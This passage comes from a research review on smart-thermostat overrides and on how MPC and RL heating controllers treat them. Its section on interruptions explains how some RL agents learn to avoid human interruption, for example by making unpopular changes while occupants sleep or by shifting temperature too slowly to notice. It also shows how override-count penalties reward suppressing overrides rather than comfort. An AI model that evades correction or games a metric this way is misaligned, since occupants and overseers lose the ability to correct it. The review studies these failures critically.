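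The dissertation tests this on 634 thermostats, each with at least 25 manual changes. Models fitted to each user predicted the timing of changes better, as measured by area under the curve, than models with a fixed comfort zone or a fixed delay. A second measure showed little difference between the three types of model. Accumulated discomfort is a plausible explanation, but these results don't rule out the simpler ones.

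### Who overrides, and in what conditions

Habit is the most consistent predictor of overrides. Sarran and colleagues found that people who often changed the setpoint on ordinary days had a different override rate during events from people who rarely changed it. Tomat and colleagues describe this result as showing that the frequent changers were more likely to intervene. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), a study of about 5,000 US households, also found that a history of overrides was critical for predicting the next one.

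Both studies also found that previous experience of events mattered. The reason is unclear, since people might get used to events or learn how to get out of them. The 2022 study found that indoor temperature and housing type mattered too. Semi-detached houses generally had the most overrides, though this could reflect who lives in them or how well they hold their temperature.

The evidence on whether event length affects overrides is mixed. Sarran and colleagues found that it affected the override rate. Kane and Sharma cite a utility pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, where 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. But Craig and colleagues found similar override rates across event lengths in their sample, possibly because the lengths didn't differ enough to show an effect.

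Outdoor temperature is another of Sarran and colleagues' main predictors. In Bourg and colleagues' smaller field test, however, the opt-out rate stayed steady as the weather got hotter. Fewer thermostats rejected the utility's signal in the first place, mostly because more of them were in cooling mode. Anyone who counted rejections together with overrides could easily mistake this drop for greater cooperation from occupants in hot weather.

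These predictors help a utility estimate how many homes will drop out, but they are less useful for inferring what any one person wants. A person who overrides often may have a poorly chosen schedule, a hot bedroom or a habit of adjusting things.

### Precooling and the size of the swing

Utilities often cool homes below the normal setpoint before an event, expecting people to stay comfortable longer. Bourg and colleagues note that evaluations of Californian programs repeatedly attribute fewer opt-outs to precooling but do not directly compare events with and without it.

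Their own field test covered 63 Californian homes with 75 thermostats and 54 events between February 2023 and July 2025. Only one of the two thermostat brands had summer tests designed to compare precooling with no precooling. In July 2024, those tests included precooling in the first week but not the second. In July 2025, days with an hour of precooling by 2 °F alternated with days without it. The setback raised the setpoint by 3 °F in both summers.

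Opt-outs were slightly more common on the precooled days, and fewer thermostats completed the event. The great majority of people who opted out did so during the setback, not the precooling. They tended to choose a setpoint about a degree lower than the one they had before the event, so an override could use more energy than returning to the earlier setpoint.

The size of the temperature swing may be the reason. With a normal setpoint of 75 °F, precooling by 2 °F and then setting back by 3 °F raises the setpoint from 73 to 78 °F, a jump of 5 °F instead of the 3 °F without precooling. In *Load Flexibility*, Sanguinetti, Alston-Stepnitz and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the same research program, and one thought the larger swing had made the household more sensitive to the heat.

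Tomat and colleagues' data fit this account, since people interrupted only 16 of 452 precooled events during the precooling. But Bourg and colleagues stress that their sample is small. The 2024 comparison is also weaker than the 2025 one, because the weather may have differed between weeks and the events were newer to people in the first week. So far there is no good evidence that precooling reduces opt-outs, and there is some evidence that it slightly increases them. Precooling may still help the grid, because the load reduction held up better in the third hour on precooled days.

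### The reasons people give

A thermostat log records the time and size of an override but not the reason for it. For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2024), Pathak, Kang and colleagues sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 households in Massachusetts and Colorado, both after thermostat changes and at random times. Participants could report what they had done in the past hour, such as opening a window or changing clothes, and give the reason in their own words.

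Of 528 responses, 220 included a reason. The table shows the main categories, and some responses fall into more than one.

| Reason | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at the time | 118 | "Too cold" |
| Conditions outdoors | 36 | "The sun is setting and it is getting dark" |
| Another person | 19 | "Others in the household would complain" |
| Routine | 18 | "Waking up" |
| A practical task | 17 | "Wanted to hear a Zoom call" |
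| Unclear | 14 | "Didn't set it right" |
| Money | 1 | "Cost of electricity" |

Pathak and colleagues conclude that 47% of the responses had at least partly non-thermal motives. The responses also cover windows, blinds, clothing and other actions, so this figure is not the share of overrides with such motives. Non-thermal reasons were less common after thermostat changes than at random times. The 47% also seems to include people who closed the blinds to keep a room cool later, which is a thermal reason in the ordinary sense. The participants were volunteers, and the study covered ordinary days rather than demand response events.

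Even when occupants override because of discomfort, the temperature at the thermostat may not show it. Kang, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal monitoring of twenty homes reveals spatiotemporal dynamics which require new models*, analyzed 1,492 satisfaction votes from an earlier phase of the same project. Of the 192 dissatisfied votes, 151 came when the temperature was within the range that the American adaptive comfort model rates as acceptable to at least 80% of people. Dissatisfaction was only slightly more common outside that range (15% of votes) than inside it (12%).

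One likely cause of overrides is that people were in rooms other than the one with the thermostat. On average, the occupied room that differed most from the thermostat reading was about 2.2 °C warmer or cooler. An override when the comfort score shows no violation may therefore be a better measure of comfort than the score.

### What the same button press can mean

Someone who lowers the cooling setpoint from 26 to 23 °C at nine in the evening may be too hot, may be acting on somebody else's request, or may have a guest staying for one night. The studies above don't count guests separately, but Pathak and colleagues' category for other people's wishes would cover them. A preference inferred from a guest's one-night stay would be wrong by the next morning.

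An override could also be part of a routine. Kang and colleagues found that one person in each of three homes tended to change the setpoint at the same hour, either 9 or 10 p.m. This suggests that the schedule doesn't match bedtime, and changing it once would probably remove the need for the nightly override.

Some overrides are accidents or come from misunderstandings. None of the thermostat users whom Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed remembered seeing the notice that an automatic event was running, so some may have changed the setpoint without knowing they were overriding an event. None of them clearly understood the savings setting, which controlled the size of the setbacks. After an explanation, one person who had been overriding because of discomfort said they would have chosen a lower level, while another, who also overrode often, wanted a higher one.

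Other people misunderstand how a thermostat works. Some think it works like a valve, so that turning it up further warms the room faster. About 20% of the users in Kane and Sharma's main sample made several manual changes in a row, which would fit this belief. Such a user might ask for 25 °C to reach 21 °C sooner, and a controller that recorded 25 °C as the preferred temperature would be 4 °C too high.

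Annoyance and distrust are harder to identify from data. In a May 2025 test by Bourg and colleagues, the software sent a new setpoint every hour and notified people up to seven times per event. No thermostat completed all the signals on any test day, which the researchers attribute to notification fatigue and dissatisfaction. But they write that thermostats of this brand rejected signals only when they were not in cooling mode, so mild spring weather could account for many of the rejections.

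### Offices, campuses and plant operators

Published override rates come almost entirely from homes. Office workers often share a thermostat or can't change it at all, and they have other ways to respond to discomfort. Langevin (2019), in *Longitudinal dataset of human-building interactions in U.S. offices*, lists clothing, windows, doors and personal heating and cooling devices alongside thermostats, and writes that the mechanisms behind how people choose among them remain largely unknown.

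Office studies more often measure how people feel about having control. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* describes Yun and others' summer-long study of 77 people in seven South Korean university buildings. The study found that people who felt more in control tended to find the temperature more acceptable. A working thermostat may therefore improve comfort even when nobody adjusts it.

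*Decoupling Office Energy Efficiency From Employees' Well-Being and Performance*, a systematic review, cites a study in which office occupants who adjusted thermostats, air conditioners or ceiling fans were more satisfied with their comfort in summer. It also cites a company that saved energy by reducing employees' control, with no significant loss of performance. The second result only weakly supports taking thermostats away, because people can work well while feeling cold.

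The most detailed non-residential account of people overriding automated control concerns operators rather than office workers. Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed four operators and administrators at a university cooling plant that had tested MPC. The operators each recalled disabling it about 2 to 12 times, usually because they needed to do maintenance or believed the chilled water store was running low. The research team's data showed that the store had not fallen as far as the operators remembered.

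At least one of their concerns was well founded. During an early test, MPC started a chiller while engineers were working inside a cooling tower, where large fans run whenever the chiller does. An objective that covers only energy and comfort does not account for the safety of people working inside the equipment. The operators had no button to disable MPC at the time, and the team added one because of the incident.

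The operators also found the tests stressful, because they remained responsible for comfort on campus without knowing what the software would do next. Some of their takeovers may have been unnecessary in hindsight, but they were reasonable for people who would have had to answer for a failure.

### Why silence is not consent

Most people who leave a thermostat alone are probably comfortable. In the homes Kang and colleagues studied, occupants reported being satisfied in 87% of their votes. Liddell and colleagues report that fewer than 18% of survey respondents in the Sacramento program, which had more than 28,000 participants by 2025, were dissatisfied with any of its components. But several other groups also leave no overrides in the log, so a lack of overrides doesn't show that someone is comfortable.

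Some occupants who do not override are not at home. The typical event in Sarran and colleagues' data began in the middle of the afternoon, when many people are at work. If people override in 13 of 100 homes but half of the homes are empty, the override rate among occupied homes is 26%. Tomat and colleagues left occupancy out of their analysis because some customers had not shared the data and motion sensors often miss people who are there.

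In other homes, occupants have nothing to override. Bourg and colleagues found that some thermostats had lost their Wi-Fi connection and never received the signal. Other thermostats rejected it, nearly always in homes where people ran the thermostat by hand. One person whom Sanguinetti and colleagues interviewed kept the system off most of the time, switching it on only when needed. If a controller took the lack of overrides in such homes as a sign that occupants were content, it would be learning from events that never took place there.

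People may also find opting out too much trouble. Lang and Okwelum (2014), in *The Mitigating Effect of Strategic Behavior on the Net Benefits*, studied 294 air conditioners around Stockton, California, in the summer of 2007. Customers had to telephone the utility or visit a website to opt out of an event, and almost nobody did. Electricity use for cooling fell by 21% during events but rose by 14% in the hours before and after them. This pattern did not appear on comparable days without an event.

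Lang and Okwelum attribute the increase to people changing their behavior. Some of the rise after the events must be air conditioners automatically catching up, but that can't explain the rise before them. People seem to have worked around the events instead of opting out, so a count of opt-outs would have suggested almost universal acceptance.

Even a wall thermostat doesn't help someone who is afraid to use it. "I'm very cautious about what buttons I press," one participant told Sanguinetti and colleagues, and another worried about spoiling the test setup. Both were taking part in a research project and may have been more careful than ordinary customers, but a guest or a new tenant could easily feel the same.

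Others may give up because the control doesn't seem to work. *Environmental Stressors and Adaptive Mechanisms in Long-Term Care Resident Bedrooms* describes a Canadian care home where spot measurements were within the required 22 to 25.9 °C, but temperature was a recurring complaint. Most interviewees said the bedroom thermostats were used regularly, but some felt that changing the setpoint had little effect and that discomfort often persisted. If those people eventually stop trying, the number of overrides will fall without anyone becoming more comfortable.

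Finally, people may respond to discomfort without changing the thermostat. In Pathak and colleagues' surveys, participants reported using a portable or secondary heater only in answer to random prompts, never after a thermostat change, which suggests that they used the heater instead of the thermostat. They reported more fan use around thermostat changes, so fans may supplement an override more often than they replace it. A heater in a cold bedroom can use more electricity than the setback saved, but a controller with only thermostat data would record the event as a success because no one overrode it.

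## How controllers treat an override

Suppose a controller has set a living room's thermostat to 19 °C, and at 18:00 somebody raises it to 21 °C. Designers can build the controller to treat this override in roughly five ways.

| Treatment | What reaches the controller | What it updates | When 19 °C returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the model | Nothing | Nothing | When the thermostat's own rules allow it |
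| Disturbance | A warmer room than planned | The plan for getting back to 19 °C | At the next control step, perhaps 19:00 |
| Temporary target | The new setpoint | The target, for a fixed time | When the hold expires, for example at 22:00 |
| Penalty | A record that somebody intervened | The policy, through the reward | Under a separate rule |
| Evidence | 21 °C, with the time and circumstances | An estimate of what the person prefers | Perhaps never |

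Some controllers combine these. One could hold 21 °C for four hours, for example, and also count the override as a penalty.

### No place for an override

Many building simulations have no occupants who can adjust the thermostat. *CityLearn v2* points out that neither BOPTEST nor Energym, another set of simulated buildings, models occupant behavior. A controller developed in such a simulation can score well and still respond poorly when a real person changes the target temperature.

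*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues, 2018) tested how two kinds of reinforcement learning (RL) handle setpoint changes in a simulated house with a comfort band of 19 to 23 °C. Model-free RL learns the value of each action directly, while model-based RL learns how the house responds to heating and then plans. When the researchers raised the setpoint, lowered it and restored it, the model-based agent adapted quickly and the model-free agent did poorly.

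This happens partly because the model-free agent received recent indoor temperatures and the outdoor temperature as inputs, but not the setpoint. Its inputs for a 19 °C living room are the same before and after somebody asks for 21 °C, so it chooses the same heating power until enough poor rewards have changed its estimates. In the test, the setpoint had changed again by then. Adding the setpoint to the inputs would be an easy improvement, as long as the agent is also trained with different setpoints.

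### A disturbance to recover from

MPC already corrects for unexpected disturbances such as an open window, and it can treat an override the same way. If an override leaves the room warmer than planned, the controller plans less heating.

In the Indiana house from the earlier field test, which has a 12 kW heat pump, an hour at full power warms the house from 19 to about 19.4 °C when it is 0 °C outside. If the controller then sends its usual hourly setpoint of 19 °C, the occupant has received a fifth of the warming they asked for and has to repeat the request. This would be a good response if they had pressed the button by accident, but a bad one if they were cold.

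Overrides can also corrupt what a controller learns about the building. In another test, Nagy and colleagues added a backup program that replaced the agent's commands whenever the room left the comfort range. The model-based agent tried to predict temperatures from its own commands, even when the backup program had replaced them. Its model never became accurate, so it kept issuing wrong commands and the backup program ended up regulating the temperature, a problem the model-free agent did not have.

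An occupant's override could mislead a learning controller in much the same way as the network failures in the Indiana test. The remedy is again for the controller to read the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from it.

### Learning while people interrupt

Even with accurate records, an override can bias what an RL agent learns about its own actions. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

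Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates. Q-learning is off-policy, which means that it can learn the value of the best behavior while something else chooses the actions. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the behavior that actually takes place, including interruptions. After each step, they move their estimate toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

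Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at 17:00. It estimates that holding 19 °C at 18:00 is worth −2, while heating to 21 °C is worth −5 because it uses more energy. The occupant chooses 21 °C. With γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, the same as if nobody had intervened. The Sarsa target is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. Sarsa therefore comes to favor earlier actions that make the override less likely. The agent could learn to preheat the room, which occupants would welcome, but it could also learn to make unpopular changes only when people are out or asleep.

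Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes safe interruptibility as learning a policy that would gather rewards optimally if there were no further interruptions. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so with a small change to its update, which then draws the next action from the agent's own policy regardless of what the person made it do.

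Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that knowing whether a method is on-policy or off-policy isn't enough to tell whether it will ignore interruptions. One on-policy version of Sarsa ends up ignoring them, just as Q-learning does. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest total reward takes interruptions into account, so it has an incentive to steer toward situations with fewer of them and to choose actions that don't trigger them.

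*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Policy-gradient methods include PPO, which several of the controllers in earlier sections use.

#### Do the assumptions hold in a building?

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward. But in a building, people often override the controller because its objective is wrong. If the reward treats 19 °C as ideal, a safely interruptible agent will, by design, learn to set 19 °C every evening, however often someone changes it to 21 °C.

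The theory also treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior rather than as part of its surroundings. An operator takeover fits this fairly well, because conventional rules replace the agent's commands for a while. A thermostat override often doesn't fit. If the agent receives the new setpoint as an input and earns reward for following it, the person has changed its task. Someone who opens a window or plugs in a heater has changed its surroundings.

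The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require a finite set of situations, each of which the agent visits infinitely often. But a heating season from November to March has only about 3,600 hours, and the weather never repeats exactly, so a guarantee that holds in the limit is of little use for predicting how a controller will behave in its first winter.

To keep exploring, the agent must also disobey some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough to disobey a share c/ln(t) of them at step t, where c is at most 1. With hourly steps and c = 1, a thermostat would still disobey 11% of overrides after a year, and most people would probably think it was broken. Setting c to 0.1 reduces this to about 1% but slows exploration.

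Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for future work, but these matter in homes, where people may adjust the heating at the same time every day. If someone asks for 21 °C at 18:00 every evening, the controller should start heating beforehand, whereas a safely interruptible agent acts as though the request will never come again.

Langlois and Everitt note that agents which ignore modifications to their actions also fail to detect and avoid damage to themselves. Such a heating controller might keep planning as though a stuck valve still worked. Safe interruptibility is a sensible goal when staff take over a plant for maintenance, but when an occupant is cold, the controller should change what it does the next evening.

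### A new target for four hours

Holding the occupant's setpoint for a fixed time is a familiar compromise. Kaspar, Nweye and colleagues tested it in CityLearn with ten simulated homes in Montreal (*Effects of occupant thermostat preferences and override behavior on residential demand response*, 2024). Each home had its own SAC agent, which set the heat pump's power every hour. An override lasted four hours, and then the schedule resumed.

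The simulated occupants came from *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024). The paper had thermostat data from 701 households but used only the 119 where people tended to raise the setpoint when it was cold indoors. This makes sense for modeling discomfort, but it leaves out homes where overrides had more to do with habit or other people.

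The model gives the probability that someone will raise the setpoint within the next hour:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bT)))

where T is the indoor temperature. For the evening, the "Average" households have a = 17.8 and b = −1.03. At 19 °C, p is about 15%, so there is a 47% chance that someone will intervene within four hours. At 21 °C, p falls to 2% an hour. For the "Tolerant" households, it is only 3% at 19 °C. A typical change is about half a degree, so a jump from 19 to 21 °C would be unusually large.

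The study compared three cases from January to March. In the first, the heating followed a normal schedule without setbacks or RL. In the second, the scheduled setpoint fell by 1.1 °C during 25 demand response events, and the researchers assumed that people were comfortable within 2 °C of the setpoint. The third used the same setbacks but let occupants override them. The table shows changes relative to the first case.

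| | Fixed 2 °C tolerance | Overrides allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | −15% | −10% |
| Electricity use over three months | −11% | −8% |
| Electricity use during events | −22% | −17% |

(The paper's abstract gives the cost saving with overrides as 12%, not 10%.) Leaving overrides out therefore exaggerated the savings, though most of the savings remained when overrides were included. The effect varied between homes, from under 1% to 34% of electricity use during events, and one home used about 2% more than it did without setbacks.

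Most of the saving over the three months must have come from outside the events, which took up only about 4% of the time. The reward probably explains this. It had no term for energy or price, but it included a penalty for any temperature above the setpoint and none for temperatures up to 2 °C below it. Keeping homes slightly cool all winter was therefore a good way for the agents to avoid penalties.

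This tolerance also weakens the override. When an occupant raises the setpoint from 19 to 21 °C, the penalty-free range moves from 17–19 °C to 19–21 °C. The agent already gets the highest possible reward with the room at 19 °C, so it has to keep the room from cooling but has no reason to warm it. The occupant could still be cold even though the thermostat shows 21 °C.

#### When the heat arrives too late

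A four-hour hold can also expire just as the room gets warm. At full power, the 12 kW heat pump would warm the Indiana house to only about 20.4 °C by 22:00, when the setpoint drops back to 19 °C.

Kaspar and colleagues observed something similar in one simulated home. The temperature fell below 16 °C, and the occupants raised the setpoint several times, eventually to 22 °C. The room took about five hours to reach 22 °C, and by then the setpoint had returned to just under 20 °C. The agent then lost reward because the room was too warm, and heating swung up and down as the agent corrected for this. Kaspar and colleagues suggest these swings contributed to the less even electricity demand in their results. The highest peak in demand also rose in both RL cases, a serious drawback for a system meant to help the grid.

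One suggestion is to give the agent the upcoming setpoints so that it can prepare. The hold could also start when the room reaches the requested temperature instead of when somebody presses the button, although a weak heat pump might then run for a very long time.

#### Fewer overrides without a penalty

The ten simulated homes had 692 overrides in three months, or about 0.8 per home per day, compared with about 0.5 in the real homes the model was based on. The share of overrides that happened during events was about five times the share of time the events took up. But the study didn't simulate overrides under ordinary heating, so it can't show whether the agents caused more of them overall.

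Over ten rounds of training, overrides became rarer and smaller, although the reward did not include them. Kaspar and colleagues interpret this as the agents learning what occupants prefer, but a simpler explanation is that the agents got better at following the setpoints. Whether a simulated occupant overrode the controller depended only on household type, time of day and indoor temperature, so better temperature control was enough to reduce overrides.

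The agents did not learn lasting changes in occupants' preferences. An occupant who now wants 21 °C every evening has to reprogram the schedule or press the button again each day.

### Counting overrides as a cost

To discourage repeated overrides, a designer can include them in the objective:

reward = −(energy cost + c × number of overrides)

The 18:00 override then reduces the agent's reward by c, and the agent learns to avoid whatever led to the override. Kaspar and colleagues considered such a penalty but left it out because they thought it could make the swings in heating worse.

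*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (Liang, Say and colleagues, 2025) describes a PPO agent that switches a simulated heating or cooling system on or off every 15 minutes. An occupant can reverse the decision for that interval, after which control returns to the agent. The agent receives a record of overrides from the last four hours.

A new override costs more if there have been others recently. One that occurred i steps earlier adds

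w_i = e − exp(i/16)

If somebody turns the heating on at 18:00 and again at 18:15, the second override adds a penalty of 1.65. The penalty would be 1.07 if they waited until 20:00, and zero if they waited until 22:00. The controller receives a small bonus for each occupied interval without an override.

As published, however, the sum leaves out the current override, so the discomfort cost rises only when someone overrides the controller more than once in an evening. Someone who comes home to a cold room and turns on the heating once every evening would never add to that cost. The agent would lose only the small bonus for that interval.

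The simulated people are also much quicker to act than those in the Quebec model. If the heating is off, the chance of an override in each 15-minute step is found by dividing the temperature difference by 3 °C and squaring the result. Someone who wants 21 °C in a 19 °C room has a 44% chance of overriding in each step and about a 90% chance within an hour, compared with 15% in an Average Quebec household. A controller trained with such responsive people gets far more information than it would in most homes.

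Liang and colleagues trained the agent on 23 days of data and tested it on seven. They report lower energy costs than with a rule-based thermostat, and their abstract describes comfort as maintained or enhanced. Their temperature results are less favorable:

| Controller | Occupied time outside 19–25 °C | Average distance from 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| RL with overrides | 10.2% | 1.8 °C |
| Rule-based thermostat | 3.1% | 0.5 °C |
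| Optimizer with perfect forecasts | 0% | 1.6 °C |

The RL figures average over all the settings in the study, including some that put little weight on discomfort and some without occupancy data, so a well-chosen setting may do better. Still, the ordinary thermostat kept people much closer to the temperature they wanted.

#### What a low override count rewards

A penalty on overrides gives the agent a reason to keep people comfortable, but it equally rewards anything else that keeps them from intervening. Liang and colleagues' sensitivity test shows this problem. They took agents trained with fully responsive occupants and lowered the maximum chance that an uncomfortable person would respond, in steps down to 50%. The rooms stayed about as far from the preferred temperature as before, but there were fewer overrides, so the total cost fell slightly and comfort improved by the agent's measure.

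Better temperature control has reduced overrides in simulation, as in the Quebec study. Hard-to-use controls also reduce the count, and they seem to have done so in the field in the Californian program, which took opt-outs by telephone or website. But the utility chose that procedure, not a learning agent. A thermostat agent usually can't redesign its own buttons, but people can, and a company that judges its products by override counts has an incentive to make overriding harder.

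A third plausible way for a controller to avoid overrides is to change the temperature too slowly for occupants to notice, though there seems to be no documented case of a learned controller doing this. An agent that lowered the temperature a little each hour might avoid the quick corrections that follow large changes and still leave the room just as cold by bedtime. This strategy could not show up in the Quebec model or in Liang and colleagues' model, because their simulated people respond to the current temperature and not to how quickly it changed.

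One safeguard is to use override counts in training but judge the controller by something else, such as room temperatures and occasional surveys. It would also help to give no bonus for an absence of overrides, which is weak evidence of comfort.

### Changing the occupants' habits

People can also adapt to the controller. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated a smart home that lost one point every time a simulated person changed the temperature or humidity. The people were also RL agents, which chose between resting, watching television and exercising, and wanted different conditions for each. The table shows how many time steps each person spent adjusting the settings.

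| Simulated person | Without smart home | With smart home |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 11 |
| B | 13 | 8 |
| C | 26 | 36 |
| D | 22 | 26 |

The smart home helped A and B as intended. C and D had a narrower comfort range and an extra reward for leaving an activity when they were uncomfortable. C began to abandon activities before finishing them, which made it harder for the smart home to learn what C wanted. C's average reward also fell from 264 to 197. The penalty on adjustments therefore didn't guarantee that a person would make fewer of them or be better off.

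When A and B shared the house, they tended to choose activities that called for similar conditions at the same time. This is a change in behavior, even if it looks like a reasonable compromise.

Suman and colleagues show that such effects are possible in principle. The people in their study follow invented rewards, so the results can't show how often a real thermostat would make someone cut short a workout. The smart home also wasn't trying to change anyone's habits, and the change in C's habits made it perform worse. Evidence from real homes would require recording what people do as well as the settings they choose, ideally before and after installation.

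### An override as evidence

A controller can also use the override to revise its estimate of what the person wants. A simple rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (requested temperature − old estimate)

With k = 0.2, the request for 21 °C moves the estimate for 18:00 from 19 to 19.4 °C. Five such evenings move it to 20.3 °C. With a larger k, the estimate adapts faster but gives more weight to requests from a guest who stays one night. The rule also treats each request as the temperature the occupant wants, so one request for 25 °C from someone trying to heat the room faster moves the estimate from 19 to 20.2 °C.

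A controller that learns only from overrides can learn the temperature a person will tolerate instead of the one they prefer. As the controller raises the evening temperature, the person at some point stops bothering to change it. If that happens at 20.3 °C, the estimate stays there even if the person would prefer 21 °C. Asking an occasional question, or trying a slightly warmer evening, could help distinguish tolerance from preference.

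Live feedback has also worked in an occupied building. Sreenivasan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it in 11 zones of a commercial building in Singapore in *Occupant-Feedback-Integrated Model Predictive Control for Air Conditioning*. Occupants scanned a code and chose "Too cold", "OK" or "Too hot". Every 18 minutes, the system counted the votes in each zone and could move the model predictive controller's target PMV (predicted mean vote) by 0.2, keeping it between −0.5 and +0.5.

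The target moved only if at least 20% of the estimated occupants had voted and there was a clear majority, for example more than twice as many "Too hot" as "Too cold" votes. These rules prevent one person from controlling a shared room, but a single cold person among ten can't move the target either. By the simplified summer formula for PMV given earlier, each step equals about 0.5 °C. A change of 2 °C would take four rounds, or 72 minutes, but the limits would stop a change from neutral at about 1.4 °C.

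The indoor temperature moved in the requested direction in 82.4% of cases. This is useful field evidence that votes affect cooling, but it doesn't show whether the change was large enough to satisfy people or how often the temperature would have moved that way anyway.

Energy use was about 12% lower on days with feedback than on similar days without it, but the feedback probably didn't cause all of the difference. Most votes were "Too hot", and meeting those requests normally takes more cooling. Carbon dioxide was also slightly lower on feedback days, which suggests that fewer people were present, as Sreenivasan and colleagues acknowledge. Their filter for occupied days required only that carbon dioxide average above 420 ppm, roughly the outdoor level, so it would have excluded few empty days.

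They also see support for PMV in the average target, which stayed near a PMV of 0. This is weak evidence, because the voting rules limited how far and how often the target could move.

#### Telling the thermostat why

A button press contains little information, and language could add some of what is missing. An occupant who raises the setting from 19 to 21 °C might say "My mother is staying tonight" or "I'm always cold after work", but only the second reason should affect next week's schedule.

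So far, this is mostly a research idea. The September 2026 review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* found seven papers mainly about comfort and interaction with occupants. They mostly cover advice, analysis of feedback and models of behavior, with little direct control of equipment. One system passes comfort requests in ordinary language to a regression or RL model, but its developers had not yet connected it to live sensors. Another study moves toward learning preferences through conversation.

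Some researchers also use language models as virtual occupants, which could give a controller far more practice than real people would tolerate. The review warns, however, that nobody has calibrated the models' answers against human thermal preferences. A controller might therefore learn to fit those answers rather than the residents' preferences.

Language models can also run the equipment without asking occupants for their preferences. *ThermoLLM* gives its model a map of how the building's spaces and equipment relate, along with recent operating history, and measures comfort by calculated PMV. Adding occupants' requests to that history would be a natural next step, but the designers would still have to decide how long each request should last and whether it should change the objective.

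## Who may override, and when it is forbidden

When someone turns up a thermostat, the change may last only two hours, stop at 22 °C or have no effect. Landlords, employers and utilities set most of these limits, and a learned controller has to work within them. Occupants may not know that the limits exist.

### Who has the last word

| Place | Who can usually change the temperature | Who can limit the change |
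|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupied home | Anyone who can reach the thermostat | The owner |
| Rented flat | The tenant, if the flat has its own thermostat | The landlord, especially with a central boiler |
| Shared office | Whoever gets to the thermostat | The facility operator |
| Home in a utility program | The customer | The utility, if the terms permit it |

One member of a household can accept a limit on behalf of everybody else. Xcel Energy, a US utility, runs a program, AC Rewards, that pays customers to let it adjust their air conditioning. Its 2019 Minnesota terms required customers to make a reasonable attempt to restrict other people's access to the thermostat. This clause follows a ban on tampering, so Xcel probably meant it to protect the equipment, but read literally, it also requires customers to try to restrict a babysitter who feels too hot from using the thermostat.

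Tenants have even less control if the landlord runs a central boiler. A landlord who pays for the heating saves money by keeping flats cool, while the tenants bear the discomfort. Housing law in many places requires landlords to provide a minimum temperature but doesn't give tenants a right to adjust the heating above it.

### Ranges, timers and controls that do nothing

The most common limit is a permitted range:

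applied setpoint = min(max(request, lowest allowed), highest allowed)

If the allowed range is 19 to 23 °C and an occupant requests 25 °C, the controller sets 23 °C. This prevents one person from overheating a shared room and limits the energy wasted by a mistaken request. The controller should still log the request for 25 °C, because otherwise nobody reviewing the data can tell that the range may be too narrow.

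Another common limit is a timer that returns the system to automatic control. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Section C403.4.2 Off-hour controls*, non-residential buildings must have controls that can let temperatures drift to 13 °C or 29 °C outside working hours. An earlier edition from the Washington State Legislature also required a manual override that ran the system for up to two hours. The 2019 edition of ASHRAE's Standard 90.1, a model energy standard for commercial buildings, likewise lists a schedule with a two-hour override as one way to comply. California's limit was longer. According to Energy Code Ace's *Section 120.2*, the state's 2016 code let owners choose between a schedule with an override of up to four hours, an occupancy sensor and a four-hour manual timer. (Energy Code Ace is a guidance service that Californian utilities administer.)

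These code provisions let someone restart a system that the schedule has switched off, but don't give that person a right to choose the temperature. A timer makes sense in an office because the last person to leave may forget to switch the heating off. But someone working there all Saturday has to press the button again every two hours.

Some wall controls have no effect. The supervisory controller may overwrite every change at its next step, or someone may have disconnected the thermostat and left it on the wall. People often suspect building managers of installing dummy thermostats on purpose, but there seems to be no reliable count. A dummy could help for a while, since people who feel in control tend to find the temperature more acceptable. But it deceives them, and once they notice, they will probably stop reporting discomfort through any control in the building. It would be more honest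 to display "fixed at 21 °C until 17:00", and people would then know to complain to someone instead.

### Colorado, August 30, 2022

The best-known lockout happened on a day when temperatures in Colorado were above 90 °F (32 °C). Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Xcel confirmed 22,000 customers in AC Rewards lost control of their thermostats "for hours", but it gives no exact start or end time.

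One of the people affected, Tony Talarico, tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home and found a message about an "energy emergency". The thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). A setpoint of 79 °F can't explain 88 °F by itself, because the air conditioner would have come on long before then. Those homes may have had higher setpoints or air conditioners too weak for the weather. Xcel may also have controlled some of them differently. Its Minnesota terms allow it to switch the compressor off for 15 minutes at a time during an event, which doesn't limit the indoor temperature.

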